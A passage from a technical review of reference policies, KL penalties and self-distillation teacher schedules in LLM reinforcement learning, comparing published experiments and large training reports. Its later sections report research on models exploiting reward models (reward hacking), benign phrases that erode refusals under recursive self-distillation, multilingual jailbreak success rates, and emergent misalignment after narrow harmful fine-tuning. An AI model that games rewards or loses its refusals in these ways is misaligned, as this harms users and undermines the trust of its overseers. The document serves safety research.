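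Kim and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both used competition mathematics and full solutions, but a moving self-teacher shortened answers in Kim's study and lengthened them in Yin's. Before training, Kim's model wrote 13,000 tokens per answer and Yin's wrote fewer than 4,000. The studies also differed in their loss. Yin and colleagues used the KL divergence with the self-teacher first, which gives a strong signal wherever the self-teacher assigns a high probability to a token and the learner assigns a low one. They also tried the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which averages each model's KL divergence from a half-and-half mixture of the two. With this loss, accuracy ended at 18.0%, below the untrained model, and answers stayed short even though the self-teacher still took the newest weights, so updating the self-teacher helps little if the loss doesn't pass on what it has learned.

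### Freshness and steadiness

A higher EMA update rate keeps the self-teacher more up to date but also moves it further at every step. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Denser ≠ Better*. They applied SDPO to models of 4 and 7 billion weights, mostly for 50 steps, and first tried update rates from 0 to 0.05. A rate of 0.01 gave the best overall results in mathematics and 0.05 gave the worst, while the frozen self-teacher (rate 0) was best for tool use.

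They then replaced the EMA with a partial refresh, which leaves the self-teacher unchanged for ten steps and then mixes in 40% of the learner at once. An EMA with an update rate of 0.05 replaces about the same share of the self-teacher's weights over ten steps, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. In a long run, both self-teachers have an average age of about 20 steps. The table shows accuracy after mathematics training, on AIME alone and averaged over five tests that include AIME.

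| Self-teacher | AIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.71% | 67.43% |
| Frozen | 56.42% | 71.88% |
| Replaced every ten steps | 57.50% | 72.94% |
| EMA, update rate 0.05 | 34.38% | 65.34% |
| 40% refresh every ten steps | 55.00% | 71.84% |

Holding the self-teacher fixed between updates added 6.5 points when its average age was kept the same. Replacing it every ten steps, instead of never, added only about one point. Nearly two thirds of the 6.5-point gain comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems here. A frozen self-teacher also has little time to go out of date in a 50-step run, so the one-point gain may understate the benefit of using a more recent copy.

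Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of schedules in *When Should the Teacher Move?* and reached a similar conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on another 210. The learner made four attempts at each question. Its self-teacher received a successful answer from another attempt or, if there was none, any available feedback. The table also gives the average *entropy* of the learner's predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.

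| Self-teacher | Accuracy at step 100 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every step | Stopped at step 16 | About 1.05 |
| Every 2 steps | 22.5% | 0.90 |
| Every 3 steps | 67.3% | 1.72 |
| Every 5 steps | 65.3% | 2.00 |
| Every 10 steps | 66.9% | 0.55 |
| Every 20 steps | 62.9% | 0.60 |
| Every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0.50 |
| EMA, update rate 0.1 | 64.5% | 1.42 |
| EMA, update rate 0.04 | 71.3% | 0.73 |
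| Frozen | 69.7% | 0.44 |

With a refresh at every step, the answers grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10. With a refresh every two steps, the model's final accuracy was below the 25% that guessing would give. Guo and colleagues argue that the key is *isolation*, a period in which the self-teacher doesn't change and so can't absorb the learner's passing errors. They chose the update rate of 0.04 to match the average age of a self-teacher refreshed every 50 steps. Refreshing every 50 steps still gave a result 4.2 points better, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

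The table's second matched pair supports the argument less well. By the same formula, a refresh every 20 steps corresponds to an update rate of about 0.1. The refreshed self-teacher gave steadier entropy, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower than the EMA's. Refreshing every 20 steps also did worse than refreshing every 10 steps or never refreshing. The winning schedule, a refresh every 50 steps, was tested in a single 100-step run, where only the refresh at step 50 could affect the result, so the run in effect used two frozen self-teachers in a row.

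Neither study explains why Yin and colleagues got their best results with a self-teacher that always used the newest weights. They used half the learning rate of the other two studies, trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and had a verified solution to every problem. Any of these differences could make it less harmful for the targets to change at every step, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

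### The task, the information and the number of tasks

The best schedule also depends on the task. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an update rate of 0.05 beat a frozen self-teacher on the training task only in science, by 72.3% to 69.5%. But training on science at that rate also lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.9% to 57.4%, whereas the frozen self-teacher lowered it only to 61.6%.

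Kim and colleagues suggest that the variety of problems matters. The chemistry questions on which self-distillation does well come in about six types, which appear in both training and testing. A confident, shortened style works on familiar types but leaves less room to recover from a wrong start on an unfamiliar one. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation learned quickly and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On competition problems outside the training set, the self-distilled model did worse than the untrained model however many problems they used. They kept the self-teacher frozen throughout, so its update schedule can't be the cause.

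What the self-teacher receives can matter about as much as when it moves. Yin and colleagues put the solution in three different places in the prompt. A self-teacher with the newest weights beat a frozen one in all three positions, but accuracy with the newest weights ranged from 56.2% to 66.0%. The extra information can also affect the learner's style. Shenfeld and colleagues saw learners begin answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed this.

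#### Several tasks in a row

Training on a sequence of tasks gives errors more time to accumulate. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen self-teacher, the learner's mathematics score reached 56.4% but fell to 34.4% by the end of the sequence, barely above the untrained model's. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end. With an update rate of 0.05, the model's scores collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the untrained model in every category.

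They ran GRPO, the method that retained the most, with a KL weight of zero, so it had no penalty for moving away from the original model. However, they list a learning rate for self-distillation that is ten times the one for GRPO, so some of self-distillation's extra forgetting may come from larger steps.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a self-teacher's targets can take the learner further than success requires. Let $P$ be the policy that matches the self-teacher. Of all policies that succeed as often as $P$, let $Q$ be the one closest to the original $\pi_0$. Then

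$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \ge 0$$

Suppose the original model solves a problem by either of two methods, 25% of the time each, and fails the other 50%. The closest policy with 90% success uses each method 45% of the time and is 0.37 nats from the original. If the self-teacher's solution uses only the first method and the learner copies it 90% of the time, the success rate is the same but the distance is 0.99 nats. This extra distance arises even with a frozen self-teacher.

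Shenfeld and colleagues had a better result with SDFT. They used an EMA self-teacher to train one model on three skills in turn, and the model kept the earlier skills while it learned the next. Their learner had expert demonstrations, and the tasks and models differed too, so comparing the two studies doesn't show what prevented the collapse.

#### How much the scores can show

Most of these schedules were tested on Qwen models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and often only once. Robert and Qader warn that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo. They also note that one question in a 30-question AIME test is worth more than three points, and that the same model's scores can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds. Yin and colleagues did see gains on Google's Gemma, where their method with a moving self-teacher scored 62.0%,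 compared with 51.0% for OPSD with a frozen one. But the two methods also put the solution in different places, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the schedule.

### Longer runs and gated refreshes

Guo and colleagues extended the chemistry training to 300 steps, and the order of the schedules changed.

| Self-teacher | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | 73.8% | 72.5% |
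| EMA, update rate 0.04 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| Frozen from step 100 | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Gated refresh | 80.9% | 80.6% |

The 50-step schedule, which had the best score at step 100, peaked at step 187 and fell to zero at step 189. By then the learner was writing repetitive text. Guo and colleagues trace the collapse to the refresh at step 150, when the learner's entropy was unusually high. That refresh copied an unstable learner into the self-teacher all at once, and later refreshes repeated the problem. Keeping the step-100 self-teacher until the end prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the refreshes after step 100 caused it.

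The 50-step schedule collapsed with all three random seeds in both chemistry and biology, though not in the single runs on physics and tool use. The EMA self-teacher never collapsed, but the learner's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 and its accuracy slipped from its peak. By step 300, the frozen original was slightly ahead of the EMA teacher.

Their remedy is to refresh the self-teacher only when three conditions hold:

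- At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
- The average reward over the last five steps exceeds its level at the last refresh by 0.05.
- The longest recent answer is no more than 3.2 times the average length.

In chemistry, these gates allowed refreshes at steps 45, 85 and 130. The learner's reward never rose by the further 0.05 required for a fourth, so the self-teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps. Accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 80.6% in that time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second condition allows at most 20 refreshes, however long training runs. A gated self-teacher therefore eventually stops changing, whereas one refreshed on a fixed schedule can keep changing for as long as training continues.

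The reward condition mattered most. Without it, the self-teacher moved six times and training collapsed at step 218. Without the minimum interval, it moved 12 times and accuracy ended at 73.1%. Without the length condition, accuracy ended at 77.1%.

Guo and colleagues set the thresholds on the 100-step chemistry runs and kept them for the other three tasks. Gated refresh had the best final score on all four, but its margin over the EMA varied from more than nine points in chemistry to about one in biology, where the test has only 50 questions. In chemistry, the EMA's best checkpoint scored within about a point of gated refresh's best, so a trainer who could tell when to stop would lose little by using the EMA.

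#### If the reward is wrong

Guo and colleagues used an exact-match reward, which the learner earns by choosing the correct option. A response with bad reasoning can still earn it. If the learner guesses at random among four options, it has a 68% chance of getting at least one of its four attempts right. A lucky answer could then become the "successful" example in the self-teacher's prompt.

A learned reward model would make the problem worse, because a gate on measured reward could trigger a refresh just when the learner had begun to exploit the reward model's errors. The same reward also determines which answers the self-teacher receives, so one mistake would affect both the targets and the timing of the refresh. The length condition would catch only exploits that make some answers unusually long. The rule also can't restore an earlier self-teacher if a refresh turns out badly, and it allows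 unlimited refreshes if the reward has no upper bound.

A safer gate would use a measure that training doesn't, such as a small set of answers that people have checked. Each refresh would use the set only for a yes-or-no decision, so the learner would have little opportunity to exploit it. The set would also have to cover more than the training task. When Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics with a frozen self-teacher, AIME accuracy rose by 24 points while accuracy on a set of logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5%. A gate that checked only mathematics would have approved that learner as the next self-teacher, despite its lower accuracy on logic puzzles.

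## What reports from large training runs show

Developers of large reasoning models disagree about whether to train against a reference policy. Some apply a KL penalty and update the reference during training, while others use no reference. Few can afford to repeat a long run with only the reference changed.

Four reports from 2025 give enough detail to compare. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, and its successor, DeepSeek-R1. *DAPO* (2025) describes how researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model with 32 billion weights. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describe further training of smaller models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. All four teams trained mainly on tasks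 whose answers a program can check.

| Developer | Starting model | β | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own base model | 0.001 | Replaced by the learner every 400 steps |
| ByteDance and Tsinghua | Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | None |
| Skywork | Distilled from R1, 7 and 32 billion weights | 0 | None |
| NVIDIA | Distilled from R1, 1.5 billion weights | 0.0001 | Reset when scores fell or stalled |

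Other developers split in the same way. Open-Reasoner-Zero and MiMo left the penalty out, Light-R1 kept it, and all three reported good results. These choices fit Lambert's 2026 summary that practitioners use a small constant β or none. But the runs in the table date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger open-weight models whose settings may differ.

The published evidence is also a biased sample. Developers have little reason to describe failed runs, so a penalty that prevented many collapses could look the same in published reports as one that did nothing. Closed laboratories publish even less. *DAPO* says that OpenAI concealed the main details of how it trained o1, and suggests that DeepSeek's report may also have left out important ones.

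### Why some developers dropped the penalty

*DAPO* argues against penalising a model for moving away from its initial version when it is being trained to reason at length. Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences want to adjust its behaviour without changing it much, but a model that learns to reason at length can move far from where it started, so the researchers consider the penalty unnecessary. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, because models learn to exploit reward models. They don't present this as a reason to drop the penalty, but a reward with fewer errors does reduce the need for it.

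The distance a model moves doesn't show that all of the movement is useful, and the report gives no result for the final method with the penalty restored. Ordinary GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, and the full method scored 50%. The report divides this gain among five changes, which don't include removing the penalty. The largest gain, 8 points, came from discarding prompts on which every reply was right or every reply was wrong.

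He and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.001 and the original model as a frozen reference. They then continued training from that checkpoint twice, once with the same penalty and once without it. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the original soon fell almost to zero, and its score on the 2024 AIME improved little after that. They therefore used no penalty for the models they released. Training raised the largest released model's average score on three mathematics and coding tests from 57.8% to 72.8%.

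A third run with the checkpoint as the reference would have shown whether the stall came from the penalty or from the age of the reference. The learner's quick return is also odd, since it had moved away from the original under the same penalty in the first stage. A change in the length limit might explain the return. In the first stage of a similar run, an answer longer than 8,000 tokens counted as wrong, and the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. The second stage raised the limit to 16,000. The reward then favoured short answers less, so the penalty could have pulled the learner back towards the original's longer style.

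### Keeping the penalty and moving the reference

NVIDIA kept a very small penalty, partly to prevent *entropy collapse*, in which the learner concentrates its probability on a few tokens early in training. Its replies to the same prompt then become nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. Without a countermeasure, entropy in NVIDIA's test fell sharply and stayed low. The penalty reduced the problem. So did a looser clipping rule from DAPO and an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy drops too low, neither of which needs an old copy of the model. NVIDIA combined the penalty with the looser clipping rule.

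NVIDIA suggests that dropping the penalty suits base models, which have to change a lot, and that its own learner benefited from the penalty because it could already reason well. However, He and colleagues started from the same family of distilled models and found the penalty harmful. Their β was ten times NVIDIA's, and they kept their reference fixed. They also used an entropy bonus, which already served one of the penalty's purposes.

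#### How a tiny penalty can stall a long run

Even a small β can stall progress if the reference stays frozen for long enough. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes how this problem led to ProRL, NVIDIA's method for prolonged training. After a few hundred steps, the model diverges so far from a fixed reference that the penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically resets the reference to avoid this.

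The survey's formula for the gradient helps explain how so small a penalty can matter. A reply's *advantage* is its reward minus the average for its group, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. In the common form of GRPO, the weight of each sampled token in the update is roughly

$$A + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the fraction compares the token's probability under the reference and the learner. Suppose half the replies in a group are correct, so the advantage is 1 for those and −1 for the rest. At NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, a token that the learner makes twice as likely as the reference does gets a correction of −0.00005, which is negligible. A token that the learner makes 10,000 times less likely gets a correction of about 1, as large as the push from a correct answer. The learner rarely samples such a token, but a single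 reply can contain thousands of tokens, and more of them become this unlikely as the learner moves away.

#### NVIDIA's eight runs

*Scaling Up RL* covers about 16,000 GPU-hours of training, which NVIDIA divided into eight consecutive runs. Validation scores fell towards the end of the first run. When the team extended that run unchanged, the score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. Validation scores continued to improve when they instead reset the reference model and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The team made two later resets while doubling the number of replies per prompt from 16 to 32, so the effect of those resets is harder to isolate.

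Even at the first reset, the team also cleared the optimiser's state (the running averages it uses to scale each update), and this might have solved the problem by itself. The controlled tests by Ackermann and colleagues are better evidence that resetting the reference can help.

The timing of NVIDIA's resets is another concern. Guo and colleagues tested a gated schedule that refreshed the self-teacher only after the learner's reward had risen, whereas NVIDIA often reset the reference after scores had fallen. NVIDIA describes the new reference only as a more recent snapshot of the learner. If that snapshot was taken after scores fell, the penalty would hold the learner near a damaged model.

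The finished model scored 14.7% higher than the original in mathematics and 13.9% higher in coding. It scored 54.8% higher on logic puzzles, but the original had lost many marks on easy puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong format.

### DeepSeek's 400-step refresh

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest copy of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the reference was on average about 200 steps old. The reference used for the last 400 steps had already been trained for 10,000 steps. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

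If all 26 rounds had converged on the same reward, which is unlikely, they would have been equivalent to one run against the original model with β at about 0.00004.

After training, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek addressed this in R1 by adding a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include a comparison with a frozen reference, so it is unclear whether an older anchor would have helped.

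DeepSeek used other measures besides the KL penalty to prevent reward overoptimisation. It used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had found that the model being trained exploits such reward models in large runs. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek had found that longer training on those scores could lead to reward hacking. This was a form of early stopping, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found worked much like a KL penalty.

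None of the four reports compares a model's honesty or refusals with and without an anchor, so they provide almost no evidence about whether an anchor preserves a model's values. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which trained DeepSeek models to judge other models' answers, offers a small hint. When β was too small, the judges tended to collapse on a few parts of the tests, including one on harmlessness. But that result concerns a model's ability to recognise harmless answers, and a model could keep that ability and still behave badly.

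### Small runs with conflicting results

Smaller experiments are easier to repeat, but their results also conflict. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there were or how far apart two objects were. They found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. They illustrate the collapse with one pair of curves, which show the reward for correct formatting.

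Liao and colleagues suggest that the nature of the task may be responsible. Another possible cause is their learning rate, which was 0.00001 for the model with 2 billion weights, ten times the rate in *DAPO*. However, they trained only a small set of added weights, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, found little difference between setting β to 0.001 and setting it to zero. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on mathematics for 500 steps at each setting, and repeated the comparison with three rewards.

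| Reward | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Correct answers, with a bonus for brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers, with a bonus for relevance to the question | 54.1% | 53.3% |

Han and colleagues infer that training was stable and that the model stayed fairly close to the original without help from a frozen reference. Their run may also have been too short for a frozen reference to make a difference. ProRL addressed a stall that begins after a few hundred steps, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 20 times as many steps as Han and colleagues did.

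### What limits change without a reference

A learner with no reference policy can still have a short-range anchor in the policy that wrote its latest batch of replies, because GRPO uses the same clipping rule as PPO. For each token, let $w$ be the learner's current probability divided by that policy's. The learner then maximises

$$\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

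where the clip function replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. If the reply was better than average, raising the token's probability stops paying once $w$ reaches $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. If the reply was worse than average, lowering the probability stops paying once $w$ reaches $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. Clipping removes the incentive to go further but, unlike a KL penalty, does not pull the learner back.

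With both limits at the usual 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% has no effective upper limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. *DAPO* concluded that clipping held back rare tokens and reduced the variety of replies, so it raised the upper limit to 0.28. NVIDIA raised it to 0.4. DeepSeek set the limit to 10, letting a probability rise elevenfold, in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. A lower limit of $1-10$ has no effect, since $w$ can't be negative.

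The next batch comes from the updated learner, so clipping acts like an anchor that is refreshed at every batch, and the changes compound. If a token's probability rose by the maximum allowed in each batch, it would go from 1% to more than 50% after 22 batches with an upper limit of 0.2, 16 with DAPO's limit, 12 with NVIDIA's and two with DeepSeek's.

Some developers add a KL penalty towards the same recent policy, as the Kimi team did for its k1.5 model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this penalty on models trained from scratch, with β at 0.04. When the reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO's error increased during training without the penalty. A copy one batch old can therefore prevent collapse, even though it preserves almost nothing of the original model.

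#### Training with no lagged copy

He and colleagues removed even the short-range anchor from some runs by making only one update per batch. The learner is then identical to the policy that wrote the replies, so $w$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. With two or four updates per batch, clipping applied, but entropy collapsed quickly and test scores no longer improved steadily. With one update, the model learned more slowly but finished with better scores.

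Their baseline run used one update per batch, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. After 2,700 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.2% on the 2024 AIME. Kim and colleagues had measured the starting model at 54.8%. A lagged copy was therefore unnecessary for stable training in this run, which had a checkable reward and fresh data for every update.

Small steps still limited how fast the model could change. The learning rate in that run was 0.000001, the same as in *DAPO*. Adam and similar optimisers usually move each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so 10,000 updates would move a weight by at most about 0.01, and by less if some updates cancelled others.

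The learner also trained only on its own outputs, which limits it to strengthening behaviour it already shows and may reduce forgetting. This does little to preserve good behaviour that training has almost eliminated, because the samples will rarely contain it.

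## Whether anchors preserve abilities, safety training and values

Training a model on its own outputs seems to reduce forgetting, and the model's KL divergence from its starting point predicts how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reached both conclusions by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from another source.

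### Abilities

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They ran reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at many settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and following instructions. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels of new skill only by losing old ones, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off.

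To find out what controls forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller network that could classify pictures of clothing and sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, and other measures explained less. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

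| Change from the starting model | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 96% |
| KL divergence, learner first | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Internal activations | 52–55% |
| Weights | 34–58% |

The first three rows use only inputs from the new task, so a trainer can calculate them without listing everything the model used to know. The best predictor swaps the two models in the usual KL penalty, so it becomes infinite if the learner gives zero probability to an answer the original sometimes gave.

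To test whether the divergence causes forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed it deliberately. They worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy while keeping the network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends on the final distribution rather than the training algorithm.

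#### Why training on one's own answers helps

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives a distribution of 75% A and 25% B, which is 0.92 nats from the original. A learner that perfectly copied a supervised dataset containing only method B would be just as accurate as the filtered distribution, but 2.30 nats from the original.

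Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the policy nearest the original model among those that always succeed. The proof assumes a simpler family of policies than a neural network provides. It also measures nearness by a divergence with the learner first, whereas the divergence that best predicts forgetting has the original model first.

Lai and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained roughly as much as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from an outside model forgot roughly as much as supervised fine-tuning.

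None of the language-model or robot runs in *RL's Razor* included a KL penalty, so the paper doesn't test an anchor. It suggests that an anchor should reduce forgetting if it keeps the learner closer to the original model at the same level of new skill.

#### Challenges to this account

Training a model on its own outputs does not always preserve its earlier skills. Wang and colleagues trained self-distilled models on four tasks in turn, and the models lost earlier skills even though they learned from their own answers.

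Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer an explanation based on which choices training changes rather than how far the model moves overall. They represent reasoning as a route through a graph, with easy steps inside clusters of similar states and hard steps between clusters. In their version of self-distillation, the self-teacher uses the newest weights and gets hints only about the hard steps. They prove that training then changes only the choices at the hinted states. Supervised fine-tuning changes the choice at every state on the demonstrated route, including easy steps that other tasks also need. If a solution has ten steps and two are hard, self-distillation adjusts two choices and supervised fine-tuning adjusts all ten.

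This seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which found that sparse weight changes don't explain retention. The sparsity there came from rounding in low-precision arithmetic and disappeared at higher precision without affecting performance. But the two results concern different things, because the graph model gives each transition its own weights, while a neural network uses the same weights for many choices. The proof also assumes that tasks compete only over easy steps.

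Retention has a drawback even in the graph model. The bound on the learner's success includes an error term that more training doesn't remove, because preserving the original's behavior also preserves some of its mistakes.

### Refusals

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* compares how frozen and moving anchors affect refusals and general abilities. Language models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a language with less training text, such as Javanese. The self-teacher receives the English version of each request, with instructions to reason in English before answering in the other language. The learner receives only the other-language version and trains to match the self-teacher.

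The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over languages. The attack rates come from two sets of harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Self-teacher | Attacks, MultiJail | Attacks, PKU-SafeRLHF | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 22.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Frozen | 10.0% | 7.6% | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| EMA, update rate 0.01 | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EMA, update rate 0.02 | 14.7% | 6.7% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
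| EMA, update rate 0.05 | 35.5% | 22.2% | 58.5% | 69.2% |

The frozen self-teacher gave the best balance, although the two slowest-moving teachers did slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF. At an update rate of 0.05, the learner improved at mathematics but lost six points on knowledge and did worse than the untrained model on MultiJail.

The jump in the attack rate at 0.05 is hard to interpret because the rate counts invalid answers as well as unsafe ones. When a related version of the method was used to train the same model, 63.8% of attacks in Swahili counted as successful, but 57.1% produced invalid answers and only 6.7% produced unsafe ones. Some of the apparent loss of safety at 0.05 may therefore be a loss of language ability.

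The task also suits a frozen self-teacher because the original model already has the safeguards that the learner needs, so the learner gains little that would improve the self-teacher. Freezing does not protect abilities, however, if the extra information is badly chosen. When the researchers gave the self-teacher ready-made refusals instead, the knowledge score of Llama-3-8B fell from 48.2% to 18.6%.

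#### When harmless phrases erode refusals

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a self-teacher that always had the newest weights. They trained two models with 14 billion weights each, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on 20 harmful requests that both initially handled safely. The self-teacher's only extra information was a short phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

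"Excellent" raised compliance with a separate set of harmful requests from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 when the self-teacher wrote the answers. When the learner wrote them, compliance reached between 47% and 57%. The phrase "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise. Performance in mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so tests of ability would not have revealed the problem.

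These figures are close to a worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest misalignment on validation questions, after excluding models that often wrote nonsense. Ordinary requests had this effect when an algorithm selected them for the purpose, but not when they were chosen at random.

Neither phrase made the original models more compliant when it appeared in their prompts. A learner that perfectly matched a frozen original would therefore refuse about as often as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the phrase slightly shifts the first few tokens of an answer and that repeated training amplifies the shift. The learner diverged most from the original in those tokens, which often determine whether the model refuses. A frozen self-teacher would prevent this amplification, but their main experiments don't include one.

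### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend self-harm when someone asks an everyday question. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty towards the safe original model prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The penalty compared the learner with a frozen copy of the original on this training data only. They asked the fine-tuned model general questions and, separately, new questions on the training subject. The table shows how often its answers were coherent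 but misaligned.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced general misconduct by more than 90% in every case. It also reduced how much the learner picked up from the training data, though by less. In medicine, the learner kept about 69% of the narrow bad behaviour but only 8% of the general misconduct. The penalty therefore seems to do more than slow the learning down. Confirming this would require a comparison with a model trained without the penalty and stopped once it had learned the same amount about the training subject.

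#### What the penalty cost

The penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign, for example, stood for another operation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of them. With the penalty, it solved no more than 1%, the same as before training.

The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a stronger penalty did more harm. A smaller model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with the penalty's strength, β, set to 0.1. With β at 1, it fell to 61.3%.

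An anchor's effect also depends on what it compares. Penalising changes in the model's internal activations, measured against the same frozen original, had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results without an anchor, by mixing in 5% carefully selected safe examples. This cut general misconduct by 94% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped algebra.

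The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. They explain emergent misalignment by arguing that a model can become bad in general with smaller weight changes than it needs to become bad in only one subject.

#### How reliable the scores are

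Most of the figures from Kaczér and colleagues come from single runs. A language model scored each answer out of 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such results change substantially with the judge and the thresholds, and don't distinguish misconduct from a general loss of ability.

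*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length accounted for most of the almost immediate recovery that misaligned models seemed to make after a few good examples. When answer lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A single good score after training is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to its next round of fine-tuning.

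#### A frozen copy as judge

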